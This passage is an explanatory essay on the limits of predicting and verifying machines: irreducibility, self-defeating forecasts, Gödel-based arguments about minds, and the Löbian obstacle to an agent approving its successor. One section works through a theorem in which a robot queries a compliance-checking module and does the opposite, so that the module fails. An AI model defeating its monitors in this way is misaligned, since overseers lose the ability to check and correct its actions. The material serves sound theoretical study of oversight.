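Philosophers and scientists have tried to define this kind of unpredictability without referring to anyone's surprise. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, but only by simulation. For the ant, the large-scale state might be "on the highway", the small-scale rules are the two for turning, and the external conditions include the white grid.

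Unlike the emergence test, this definition doesn't mention an observer, so a state can't lose the label just because engineers get used to it. The word "only" makes the definition hard to apply, because a state is weakly emergent if there is no way to derive it except simulation, and failing to find another way doesn't prove that there is none. The halting of the five-state winner would have looked weakly emergent to anyone who didn't know Michel's rule. Calling the fourteen calculations a faster simulation would broaden "simulation" so much that the definition would exclude very little.

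In the 1980s, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram introduced a related idea, computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after t steps with much less work than running all t steps. Wolfram expects many simple systems to be irreducible. His best-known example, Rule 30, fills a grid row by row, setting the colour of each cell according to three cells in the row above. Starting from a single black cell, it produces a middle column that looks random. Rule 30's irreducibility was still a conjecture in 2019, when Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether the work needed to compute the n-th cell of this column must grow at least in proportion to n.

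The ant also shows that a process can be irreducible for only part of its run. There may well be no shortcut for predicting its first 10,000 steps, but there certainly is one for the next billion. The same could be true of a robot that wanders erratically while exploring a building and then follows a fixed patrol.

### What prediction must cost

We can prove that prediction is expensive if the predictor has to work for every program. The proof gives a time limit to the program that does the opposite. Suppose a predictor H takes any program B and any number t, and correctly determines whether B, run on its own text, answers "yes" within t steps. Suppose also that H always needs far fewer than t steps. We can then write a program D that takes any program B as input and proceeds as follows:

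1. D sets t to 2ⁿ, where n is the length of B's text.
2. D runs H to find out whether B answers "yes" on its own text within t steps.
3. D gives the opposite answer.

Now we run D on its own text. H is fast and D does little besides run H, so D finishes well within the time limit. D answers "no" if H predicts "yes", and "yes" otherwise. H is wrong either way, so no predictor that is always right can greatly outpace every program it predicts. This is the core of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

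The theorem is about the number of computational steps rather than elapsed time, so a computer a thousand times faster than the one on board can run the robot's program ahead of the robot, provided it has the inputs. The theorem is also about the worst case, so a predictor that fails on D might still be quick and correct for every delivery robot anyone ever builds.

*On the Predictability of Coupled Automata*, by Samuel Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, first appeared in 1990 and studies groups of identical small automata. At each step, a common signal tells all the automata how to change, and this signal depends only on how many of them are in each state. If the rule for the signal also gives the same result when the names of the states are swapped, a fast algorithm can predict the group's behaviour even in the distant future. For other rules, prediction can be PSPACE-complete.

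PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. A group of n automata with k states each has a finite number of combined states, kⁿ, so its future is decidable, like that of any robot with finite memory. But 100 automata with ten states each already have 10¹⁰⁰ combined states.

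A similar result exists for a variant of Langton's ant that adds a third kind of cell, which the ant crosses without turning. As Etse recounts, Tatsuie Tsukiji and Takeo Hagiwara proved that deciding whether this ant ends up in a cycle is PSPACE-complete. Their proof relies on the third kind of cell, which lets the ant travel the same path in both directions. It is unclear whether any natural question about the ordinary ant in a finite region is as hard.

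A fast method for solving a PSPACE-complete problem would have consequences that most computer scientists have long considered impossible. Such expectations can be wrong, so the label doesn't prove that a problem is slow to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Hundreds of studies rely on this hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The researchers who proposed it were helping to organise an independent review of the claims. If the claims are right, some predictions that seemed to need an impractical amount of computation may need less. The time hierarchy theorem holds either way, because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

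These results concern whole families of programs or starting patterns, so they don't show that a given robot has no shortcut. For a single robot at a single step with known inputs, a tiny program that prints the right answer always exists, but the maker doesn't know which one it is. To prove that a robot is unpredictable in practice, researchers would have to show that every method of finding the answer with little computation fails, and they can rarely prove such things even about very simple programs.

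### Short statements with long proofs

Proofs can also be too long to be of any use. Whatever limit we compute from the length of a claim, some provable claims need proofs longer than that limit. Otherwise, a program could find out whether any claim was provable by checking every text up to the limit, and Church and Turing showed that no program can do this for all claims.

We can limit the robot that stops at red lights unless it finds a contradiction in the axioms of set theory, ZFC, so that it searches only derivations of up to n symbols. If it finds no contradiction among them, it ends the search and keeps stopping at red forever. If ZFC is consistent, it can prove that the limited robot always stops at red, because there are only finitely many derivations to check, but it cannot prove the same of the original robot.

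The proof may nevertheless be far too long to write down. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work, and Pavel Pudlák, in a paper of 1986, studied the claim that a theory has no contradiction of up to n symbols. They showed that for large n, the theory's own proofs of this claim need at least nᶜ symbols, where c is a positive constant. The claim itself is short, since writing n takes only as many digits as n has. If c were as small as one tenth, the proof for n = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would need 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (Pudlák also showed that the length needn't grow faster than some fixed power of n, so there is a better method than listing all the derivations.)

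If we add the axiom that ZFC is consistent, we can show very briefly that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in up to n symbols, because it has no such proof of any length. Stronger axioms can therefore shorten old proofs as well as settle new questions. Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936. When we move to the next order of logic, for instance by allowing statements about sets of numbers as well as numbers, some theorems get shorter proofs, and no computable function bounds how much shorter they get.

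Mathematicians seldom know whether a long proof is longer than necessary. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, can be stated in one sentence, and a 744-state Turing machine has been built that halts only if the hypothesis is false. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof. The 744-state machine therefore never halts. A much shorter proof may exist, and the length of this one is no evidence against it.

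### Reading the code and watching the replies

Everything so far assumes that the maker has the program. Someone who sees only what a machine does has to infer its rules from its behaviour, and Turing illustrated in 1950 how hard that can be. He was responding to the idea that if people's behaviour followed fixed laws, we could discover those laws by watching. He had set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

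Trying every number, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years. In principle, far fewer replies would be enough to identify the program. If a unit of storage is one binary digit, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of this size, or about 10³⁰¹. If a wrong program matches the true one only by chance, it has a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of giving the same reply to a given number, so nineteen replies would probably rule out every wrong program. But nobody could check 10³⁰¹ programs to find the one that was left, and there may be no quicker method.

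Turing, who had the code, could find the reply to any number in two seconds by running it. The rules of Langton's ant are easy to work out, but knowing them doesn't help as much. The ant uses both rules in its first five steps, so an attentive onlooker could soon guess them. The onlooker would then know as much about the ant's design as Langton did, but would still have to work through some 10,000 steps to find the highway.

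## Robots that learn what has been predicted of them

A robot can receive a forecast of its own behaviour as an input, and may then behave differently because of it. Langton's ant, by contrast, follows the same path whether or not anyone predicts it.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork in the path, where a screen shows its maker's forecast of which way it will turn, either "left" or "right". The robot reads the forecast with a camera and is programmed to turn the other way. The maker can derive what the robot will do after either forecast, but neither will be correct once it is on the screen. If f(P) is the turn that follows forecast P, a correct forecast must be a fixed point of f, meaning that f(P) = P. Here f(left) = right and f(right) = left, so there isn't one. Forecasts like these are self-defeating, because announcing them makes them false. A faster computer or stronger axioms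 wouldn't help, because the maker can already derive how the robot will respond to each forecast.

The maker can still predict the turn correctly in private, by showing "left" on the screen and sealing a slip that says "right" in an envelope. An act claim takes the inputs as given, and the word on the screen is an input, so the turn will not surprise a maker who knows what the screen shows.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine that physics is deterministic and that scientists scan the flat of a cook, John Smith, one evening. A computer locked in a safe then simulates his night to find out what he will make for breakfast. The simulation may finish only after he has eaten, so the safe lets the scientists show him that nothing he did in the morning influenced it. It also keeps the forecast from John, who might otherwise cook something else out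 of spite.

A robot can defy a forecast only if it receives the forecast in time. *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a blog post, discusses the argument that no device can predict everything, since a person who hears "you will watch TV" can listen to the radio instead. It objects that this argument assumes predictions are fast. If predicting one day ahead takes more than a day, the person has no forecast to defy. The assumption holds for the robot at the fork, whose two rules take seconds to work through.

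### What Popper, MacKay and Lloyd showed

The demon in the blog post's title is an imaginary being that calculates the whole future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no such predictor could exist inside the world it predicts. He was denying what the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers call "embedded predictability", the ability of some part of a universe, such as a person or a computer, to predict all the universe's future events. They note that Popper distinguished this from determinism.

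According to Takács's article on the paradox of predictability, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's work. As a simple illustration, suppose we ask a machine, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Whether it prints "yes" or "no", it is wrong. But someone else who has the machine's program can work out which word it will print, and so can answer the question correctly. Popper's conclusion limits what a machine can predict about itself, but it doesn't prevent a second machine from predicting the first, as long as the first never receives the prediction.

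Takács goes further and concludes that an omniscient predictor cannot exist "even in a Platonic sense", and that scientific determinism contradicts itself. The robot at the fork doesn't support either conclusion. Its rules determine every turn, and a predictor that kept its predictions in sealed envelopes could get all of them right. Determinism contradicts itself only if it also requires that someone inside the world can always announce what will happen.

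Donald MacKay, a physicist who moved into brain research, argued for a limit that doesn't depend on anyone trying to defy a prediction. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) was willing to study the brain as he would the heart or the lungs. In an article in *Mind* that year, on the "logical indeterminacy" of a free choice, he supposed that a scientist had a complete and accurate description of someone's brain, and assumed that any change in her beliefs changes her brain. Believing the description would therefore make it out of date. The scientist could adjust it to be accurate if she believed it, but then it would be inaccurate if she didn't, and she would make no mistake by rejecting it. So there is no complete description of her brain that she would be right to believe and wrong to reject.

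MacKay's argument is about the whole state of the brain, so it may not apply to a forecast of a single act. Suppose a robot saves every forecast to its memory but always turns left. Saving a forecast changes the memory, so a complete description of the memory made beforehand is no longer accurate. The forecast "left" is still correct, whether or not the robot receives it. The argument applies to a choice only if receiving the forecast could change that choice.

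In *A Turing Test for Free Will*, Lloyd (2012) models anything that answers yes-or-no questions by systematic rules as a Turing machine, which he calls a decider. The halting problem implies that no program can foresee every decider's decisions. If deciders have a time limit, the time hierarchy theorem implies that a program that foresees all their decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. Both proofs use a program that acts against the forecast, like the robot at the fork, but computes the forecast itself instead of reading it from a screen.

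Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if their decisions are determined, because they can't know the outcome until they have thought the matter through. He adds that anyone else predicting those decisions must, on average, do at least as much computation as the person deciding. But the theorem covers only the worst case, and a badly written robot might take a million steps to reach a decision that its maker can derive in ten.

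### A module that the robot can consult

In practice, a forecast may come from an inspector rather than the maker. The first theorem of van Leeuwen and Wiedermann uses the halting problem and robots with potentially unlimited memory. Their second theorem, which uses neither, concerns an observer who wants to know whether one robot's message to another will comply with a rule.

Suppose the rule is that no robot may urge another to cross the road at a red light. The observer has a module, which can be a program or any other deterministic device. The module receives the sender's program, the receiver's program and current state, and the receiver's situation, and must correctly answer "yes" or "no" to whether the sender's message will comply. The theorem covers every non-trivial rule. A rule is non-trivial here if, in at least one situation on an agreed list, one available message always complies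 and another always breaks the rule, whichever robots are involved. The red-light rule is non-trivial because "wait" complies at a red light and "cross" doesn't.

Now an engineer writes a program A for a robot that can use the same module. When the robot is about to send a message to another robot at a red light, it proceeds as follows:

1. It retrieves the other robot's program, B. If B is longer than A, it sends whatever an ordinary robot would send.
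2. Otherwise it runs the module to find out whether a robot with program B would comply if it sent a message to this same receiver.
3. If the module returns "yes", it sends "cross". If the module returns "no", it sends "wait".

Suppose both robots run program A. The observer uses the module to check whether the first robot's message to the second will comply. Since B is now the same program as A, the first robot gives the module the same input as the observer does. If the module returns "yes", the robot sends "cross" and breaks the rule, so the module is wrong. If it returns "no", the robot sends "wait" and complies, so the module is wrong again.

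The length limit in step 1 ensures that the robot never has to store a program longer than its own. The module must also be "feasible", meaning that its running time and memory are bounded in terms of the size of its inputs. If the robots have no memory limit, the proof rules out every such module, feasible or not. The proof still allows the maker to derive the message, since anyone who knows that the module returns "yes" for this input also knows that the robot will send "cross".

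One of the proof's assumptions, which a real observer doesn't have to accept, is that the robot can use the module. An observer could keep the module off the network, and if nobody else can copy the device, no robot will be able to consult it. The theorem therefore covers modules that aren't algorithms only if robots can use those too. Secrecy gives less protection if the module is a program, because someone may obtain or rewrite it, and a module that is supposed to be correct about every robot has to be correct about a robot containing its own copy. But the copy has to fit in the robot's memory, so the bounded-memory version of the theorem doesn't apply to a module that needs a thousand times as much memory as any robot has, unless robots can query it remotely.

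The robot and the observer must also get the same answer. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann ensure this by stipulating that, in the listed situations, a message depends only on the sender's program and on information about the receiver. If it also depended on the sender's battery level, for example, the module would need the battery level too, and the robot's query might differ from the observer's.

The module must answer every query with "yes" or "no". A real inspector could return "don't know", or refuse to certify any robot that contains a copy of the module. Finally, engineers must be free to combine parts of programs, so that A counts as a valid program. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann argue that the programming framework would otherwise not be universal enough, but they also suggest limiting which programs are allowed. A regulator might accept a less universal framework.

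The theorem doesn't affect an output filter like the one that replaces "drive" with "stop" at a red light. Such a filter could block "cross" after the robot has composed the message. The filter makes no forecast, so the robot can't defeat it by doing the opposite of what was forecast.

### When a correct announcement exists

Social scientists face the same problem when they publish predictions about people who can read them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, argued that such predictions can still be correct, which some had thought impossible. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises their argument. Let R(P) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces P. If R is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast never make the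 outcome jump, and its values stay within fixed bounds, then Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some forecast P* comes true when announced, meaning R(P*) = P*.

To apply this to the robot at the fork, let the screen show a number p, the announced chance that the robot will turn left. The robot then turns left with chance

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

If the maker announces a 0.9 chance of a left turn, the chance falls to 0.18. If the maker corrects the forecast to 0.18, the chance rises to 0.756. A forecast p is correct when it equals the chance that results from announcing it, which is 0.9 − 0.8p. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.8p gives p = 0.5.

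For a single chance, continuity is enough. R(p) − p is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1, so if it changes without jumps, it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

This answers a different question from the one the first robot raised, which was about the turn itself, because the correct announcement gives only the chance of a turn. Listeners can't tell from a forecast of 0.5 which way the robot will go. Suppose the robot draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and turns left if u is less than 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the announced chance of a left turn. A maker who knows u can derive the turn and seal the answer in an envelope. But if u lies between 0.1 and 0.9, announcing a certain left (p = 1) makes the robot turn right, and announcing a certain right (p = 0) makes it turn left. In about 80% of cases, therefore, announcing either definite forecast makes it false.

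If the robot uses no random numbers, its chance of turning left is always 0 or 1, so any reaction to the forecast makes that chance jump from one to the other. For example, the robot might turn left when the announced probability p is at most 0.5 and right otherwise. No announcement is then correct. Even 0.5 is wrong, because announcing it makes a left turn certain. The same goes for the inspector's module, which can return only "yes" or "no".

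Continuity is more plausible for crowds, such as the voters in Simon's paper. If a thousand robots have values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share turning left is always close to 0.9 − 0.8p, and a forecast of 50% is correct to within about one robot. Palacio-Vera obtains a similar result for "hermits", people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers may when trying to avoid a traffic jam. In his model, if a group contains a significant proportion of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is.

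Palacio-Vera also points out that forecasters have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the robot's camera fails half the time, and when it fails the robot turns left with chance 0.9. Its overall chance of turning left becomes 0.9 − 0.4p, and the correct announcement is about 0.64. A maker who didn't know about the camera would announce 0.5, and the robot would turn left 70% of the time. Robot makers are better placed than economists to know R, since they can read the reaction in the program. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

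There can also be more than one correct forecast. If a robot always turns the way the screen indicates, both "left" and "right" are correct, and the maker chooses the turn by choosing the forecast. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post, describes an AI predictor that keeps revising its forecast to allow for people's reactions until it reaches a fixed point. Its forecasts may then come true because people believe them, so a perfect record doesn't show that the same forecasts would have been right if nobody had seen them.

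## Robots that reason as well as their makers

Suppose a delivery robot carries a theorem prover with the same axioms and rules that its maker uses, so that with enough time it could prove anything the maker could. The incompleteness theorems then limit the robot's reasoning as well as the maker's reasoning about the robot. Some philosophers have concluded that no machine could match its maker's mind. Others conclude only that the maker could not prove such a robot's reasoning to be reliable.

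### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, first read to the Oxford Philosophical Society in 1959, Lucas (1961) argued that no machine is an adequate model of a mind. He takes a machine to have a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. We can write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, so whatever the machine produces as true is a theorem of a formal system. The machine may choose at random between permitted steps, but it can't take a step that the rules forbid. If the system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G, which amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system", and the machine can't produce G as true. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, and so can do something that the machine can't.

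Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, puts the argument as a reduction to absurdity. Let S be the set of mathematical sentences that I accept, and suppose that my mind is equivalent to a Turing machine. A program can then list S, so some true sentence G does not follow from S. But I can see that G is true, so I accept it, which means that G is in S.

Adding G to the machine's axioms, or strengthening them in any other way, only gives the machine a new Gödel sentence. Turing had pointed out that a person who outwits one machine in this way has not outwitted all machines at once. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to outwit them all at once. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a definite machine that is supposed to do everything a mind can do, and a single failure of that machine refutes the claim.

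The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that the brain must depend on physical processes that no computer can simulate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that the argument, if sound, would also refute the influential theory that the mind is a computer. The argument has met many objections.

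### Critical size

Near the end of his paper, Lucas takes up Turing's comparison of an idea presented to a mind with a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a pile below the critical size, the disturbance dies away, but in a larger one it can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, because an idea presented to them prompts on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and may respond with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

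Some arithmetic shows why size might matter so much. If each idea prompts m further ideas on average, and m is less than 1, a single idea leads to

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

ideas in all, counting itself. That makes 10 ideas when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. Once m reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Turing didn't regard the analogy as a convincing argument, and classed it among "recitations tending to produce belief".

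Lucas took Turing to be suggesting that sufficiently complex machines would be quite unlike simple ones. He found this implausible but conceded that a machine above a certain level of complexity might stop being predictable "even in principle" and begin to do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it. He was willing to say that such a thing had a mind of its own, and that people would then have a second way of bringing minds into the world, by building them from valves and relays as well as by having children. But it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", because mechanists claim that we can understand the whole from the operations of its parts.

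The concession does not weaken Lucas's position, since he defines "machine" so that no counterexample could count as one. It also seems wrong about complexity, since we can derive every act of a digital machine from its program and inputs, however long the program is. For example, a program that lists theorems and obtains two new ones from each old one is supercritical in Turing's sense. Yet it may be only a few lines long, and anyone with enough time can derive its ten-thousandth theorem.

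### The assumption of consistency

The standard objection to Lucas is that G is true only if the system is consistent. If T is the robot's theory, T proves "if T is consistent, then G". The robot can therefore follow Gödel's reasoning as far as a person can. To conclude that G is true, the person has to add that T is consistent, and needs some reason to believe it.

Lucas knew of this objection from the logician Hartley Rogers, and of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's related suggestion that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G, so Lucas couldn't find anything that it fails to prove. He answered that human inconsistencies are like a machine's occasional malfunctions, mistakes rather than policies, and that people withdraw one half of a contradiction when they notice it. He also considered a machine that proves both p and not-p and then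 discards whichever has the longer proof. He thought such a machine would be irrational, because it would accept an inference in one place and reject the same kind of inference in another. Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof of a system's consistency inside that system, but a mind can still argue for it informally from outside.

These replies show that people try to be consistent, which is different from knowing that they are. Engineers could also program a robot to give up an axiom that leads to a contradiction. Informal confidence in a system's consistency has also failed before. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic seemed acceptable to him until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them. Someone who had applied Lucas's method to Frege's system would have declared its Gödel sentence true and unprovable, although the inconsistent system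 proved every sentence, including that one.

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, finds an equivocation in the claim that the mind can prove more than a machine. Gödel's theorem implies that a consistent machine, which Benacerraf names Maud, can't prove its Gödel sentence from its own axioms by its own rules. Lucas can't do that either. He can perhaps prove the sentence informally, but Gödel's theorem is about formal proofs, so it doesn't follow that Maud can't prove it informally too.

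### Not knowing which machine one is

Lucas's game begins when someone gives him the description of a machine. If he is a machine himself, he may never be able to recognise his own description. Benacerraf's paper is best known for this possibility, that I may be a machine but can't know which one. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, states the conclusion more exactly. For any machine e, if a suitably idealised version of me is e, then I can't prove that I am e. I could still have very good inductive evidence for it, for example if e had agreed with me about thousands of theorems. According to Shapiro, Gödel had already made essentially this point in a lecture.

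To see why a proof is impossible, suppose a robot knows two things about itself:

- What it knows is exactly what machine e lists.
- Everything it knows is true.

It can then infer that machine e never lists a falsehood such as 0 = 1. This means that the robot's own theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So a consistent robot can't know both things.

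In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt made the argument precise in a formal language with a symbol K for "I know that". Let φ(x) be a statement about a number x, and let W_e be the set of numbers that machine e lists. We can then express "I know which machine I am" and "I know that I am some machine" as follows:

∃e K ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

K ∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

The formulas differ only in the order of "there is a machine" and "I know". Reinhardt proved that the upper one, for a suitable φ, contradicts a standard theory of knowledge and arithmetic in which the knower knows that its knowledge is true. He conjectured that the lower one does not, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Carlson's proof relied on deep results about infinite ordinal numbers, and *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) gives a more elementary proof of a weaker result. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the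 Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) recalls Reinhardt's proof that the same theory is consistent with the idealised mind in fact being a Turing machine. The theory therefore can't prove that the mind is not a machine.

A machine can know its own code if it doesn't also know that everything it knows is true. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs such a machine. For each number n, it takes a list of axioms Σ(n), which includes arithmetic and the claim "what I know is exactly what machine n lists". It then uses a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, which lets a program refer to its own text, to find an n for which machine n lists the consequences of Σ(n), so that the claim about n is true. The resulting machine knows its own code. Everything it knows is true, but it doesn't know that.

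Makers know the code of the robots they build, but they may not be able to know that a robot reasons truthfully. Alexander describes families of machines in which each machine knows the exact code of all the others, but knows that another machine is truthful only if that machine is below it in a certain ordering. A maker above the robot in such an ordering can know both the robot's code and that it reasons truthfully. For example, if the robot reasons from the usual axioms of arithmetic and its maker uses the axioms of set theory, ZFC, the maker can prove that all the robot's theorems are true. If the robot also uses ZFC, the maker needs stronger axioms to prove this.

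A maker therefore can't prove, from the axioms it shares with its robot, that the robot's reasoning never goes wrong. The maker can still prove many other things, such as that a relay keeps the motors off at red lights. It can also check any proof the robot produces, because checking one proof doesn't require a guarantee about the others.

### Makers who make mistakes

These results concern reasoners who are consistent or even always truthful, and real makers are neither. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, explains a theorem meant for fallible reasoners as well. It concerns an agent A and a piece of software S that tries to tell which programs halt. A may be a person, a team or a robot, since the theorem treats it simply as a function from coded questions to coded answers. S may give wrong answers or none. The proofs belong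 to a formal system F, which contains arithmetic and some additional true axioms and proves no false arithmetical sentence. According to the theorem,

if A can correctly deduce correctness-related properties of S, then A can correctly deduce that S lacks A's capability for solving halting problems.

The condition has four parts:

- For every program P, A can prove either that S gives a wrong answer about P or that it doesn't.
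- If F can prove which answer S gives about P, A can produce such a proof.
- A can prove that whatever S outputs is an attempt to answer the question it received.
- A can combine these results with the additional axioms, using up to three further steps from "p" and "if p then q" to "q".

The proof uses a program S′ that runs S to determine whether S′ halts and then does the opposite of S's answer. If A proves that S is wrong about S′, A can find out which answer S gave and conclude that the other one is correct. If A proves that S is not wrong, S must have given no answer, because S′ makes any answer wrong. S′ then waits forever, and A can prove that it never halts. In both cases A correctly determines whether S′ halts, which S fails to do.

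A simple example of S is an emulator that answers "halts" if the program it runs stops. We can easily prove that it never gives a wrong answer, and that it never answers about S′, because each keeps waiting for the other.

Unlike Lucas, Charlesworth requires A to be right only about S. But if S had all of A's capability for solving halting problems, A couldn't meet the conditions, because A would then correctly deduce something false. A team of makers can't meet the conditions for a program that solves halting problems as well as the team does. With one further assumption, Charlesworth takes the theorem to imply that no agent, human or artificial, can fully understand itself in a strict deductive sense.

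These conditions are hard to meet, however, because the makers must be able to determine, for each of infinitely many programs, whether S errs about it. They could do this for software designed with the proof in mind, but probably not for software that relies on rules of thumb. The theorem also guarantees only one kind of failure, on a program built from S itself, and a delivery robot may never need to solve such a problem.

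### Approving a successor

A robot that can reason about programs can become a maker itself, for instance by writing its own next control program. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that, for an agent that is part of its world, its future self is another part of the environment. Alignment researchers call an agent "tiling" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* asks how the original agent can trust that the later ones will keep similar goals. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that trust based on proof meets a problem immediately, even when the goal stays the same.

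Suppose a robot takes an action only when it has a proof, in a theory T, that the action is safe. It designs a successor with a faster processor, the same theory T and the same rule about proofs. Before switching the successor on, it has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It can't check the actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will meet or what proofs it will find there. So it tries to reason about an arbitrary action b:

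1. If the successor takes action b, it has found a proof in T that b is safe. (This follows from the successor's design description.)
2. Therefore T proves "b is safe".
3. Therefore b is safe.

Step 3 depends on the principle that whatever T proves is true. If □X stands for "T proves X", the robot needs T to prove □X → X, where X is "b is safe". This looks like a formality for a robot that already acts on T's proofs. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that the formality is almost never available. Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists among the pitfalls for highly intelligent systems, is

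if T ⊢ □X → X, then T ⊢ X.

T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only for sentences X that it already proves. So if the robot could carry out step 3 for every action b, T would prove that every action is safe, including driving into a pedestrian. The robot could prove that its successor is safe, but only because it could prove that any action is safe.

We can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves □X → X, and let T′ be T with the extra axiom "not X".

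1. T′ proves that T doesn't prove X, because otherwise X would be true, contrary to the extra axiom.
2. If T′ were inconsistent, T would prove X, since deriving a contradiction from "not X" is a way of proving X.
3. T′ can carry out this reasoning itself, so from steps 1 and 2 it proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. T′ is therefore inconsistent, and by step 2, T proves X.

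This is the Löbian obstacle. The robot trusts T in practice but can't prove in T that T is trustworthy. The successor may still be safe, and T may still be free of error. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) states, a machine considering changes to its source code can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

The same problem affects logics of knowledge that make a reasoner logically omniscient and also assume, as they commonly do, that it knows what it knows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains that these assumptions yield Löb's theorem once the language contains sentences that refer to themselves, and that several standard logics of knowledge and belief then become inconsistent. A logically omniscient reasoner who also knows that all its knowledge is true is therefore an idealisation that works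 only while the reasoner doesn't think about such sentences. The paper proposes two replacements for the standard logics.

### Ways round the obstacle

A robot can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and continue in the same way up to T₅. A robot that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on down to T₀. The robot that uses T₀ can't approve another that uses T₀. Each successor can prove less than the robot that approved it, even if it is faster.

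Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless sequences of agents in two ways. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each agent can justify switching on the next, and their deductive power never falls below a chosen level. Alexander found that his families of machines can't exist if the ordering descends forever and the machines know some elementary facts about ordinals. The trust between Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents must therefore be narrower than full knowledge of one another's truthfulness.

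*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A delivery robot might rewrite its program for finding proofs but keep its old proof checker, which would have to accept each proof before the robot acted on it. This design is sensible and similar to the filter that blocks "drive" at a red light. However, it rules out improvements to the checker, and the robot still has to trust the checker's theory without a proof that it is sound.

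The robot could also reason with probabilities instead of requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilities. In a draft from the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues proved that a reasoner can assign probabilities to all the sentences of its language and know those probabilities almost exactly. More precisely, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does.

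A self-referring sentence shows why they had to settle for "almost". Let L be the sentence "my probability for L is below 0.5". If the probability were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of L, making the probability 1. If it were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that L is false, making the probability 0. So the probability must be exactly 0.5, and the reasoner can't tell whether it is 0.5 or slightly less. The proof shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but doesn't provide a program that computes it.

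*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, provides a program, but it is far too slow to use. The program assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them day by day as it finds more proofs. Each probability serves as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. The program sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

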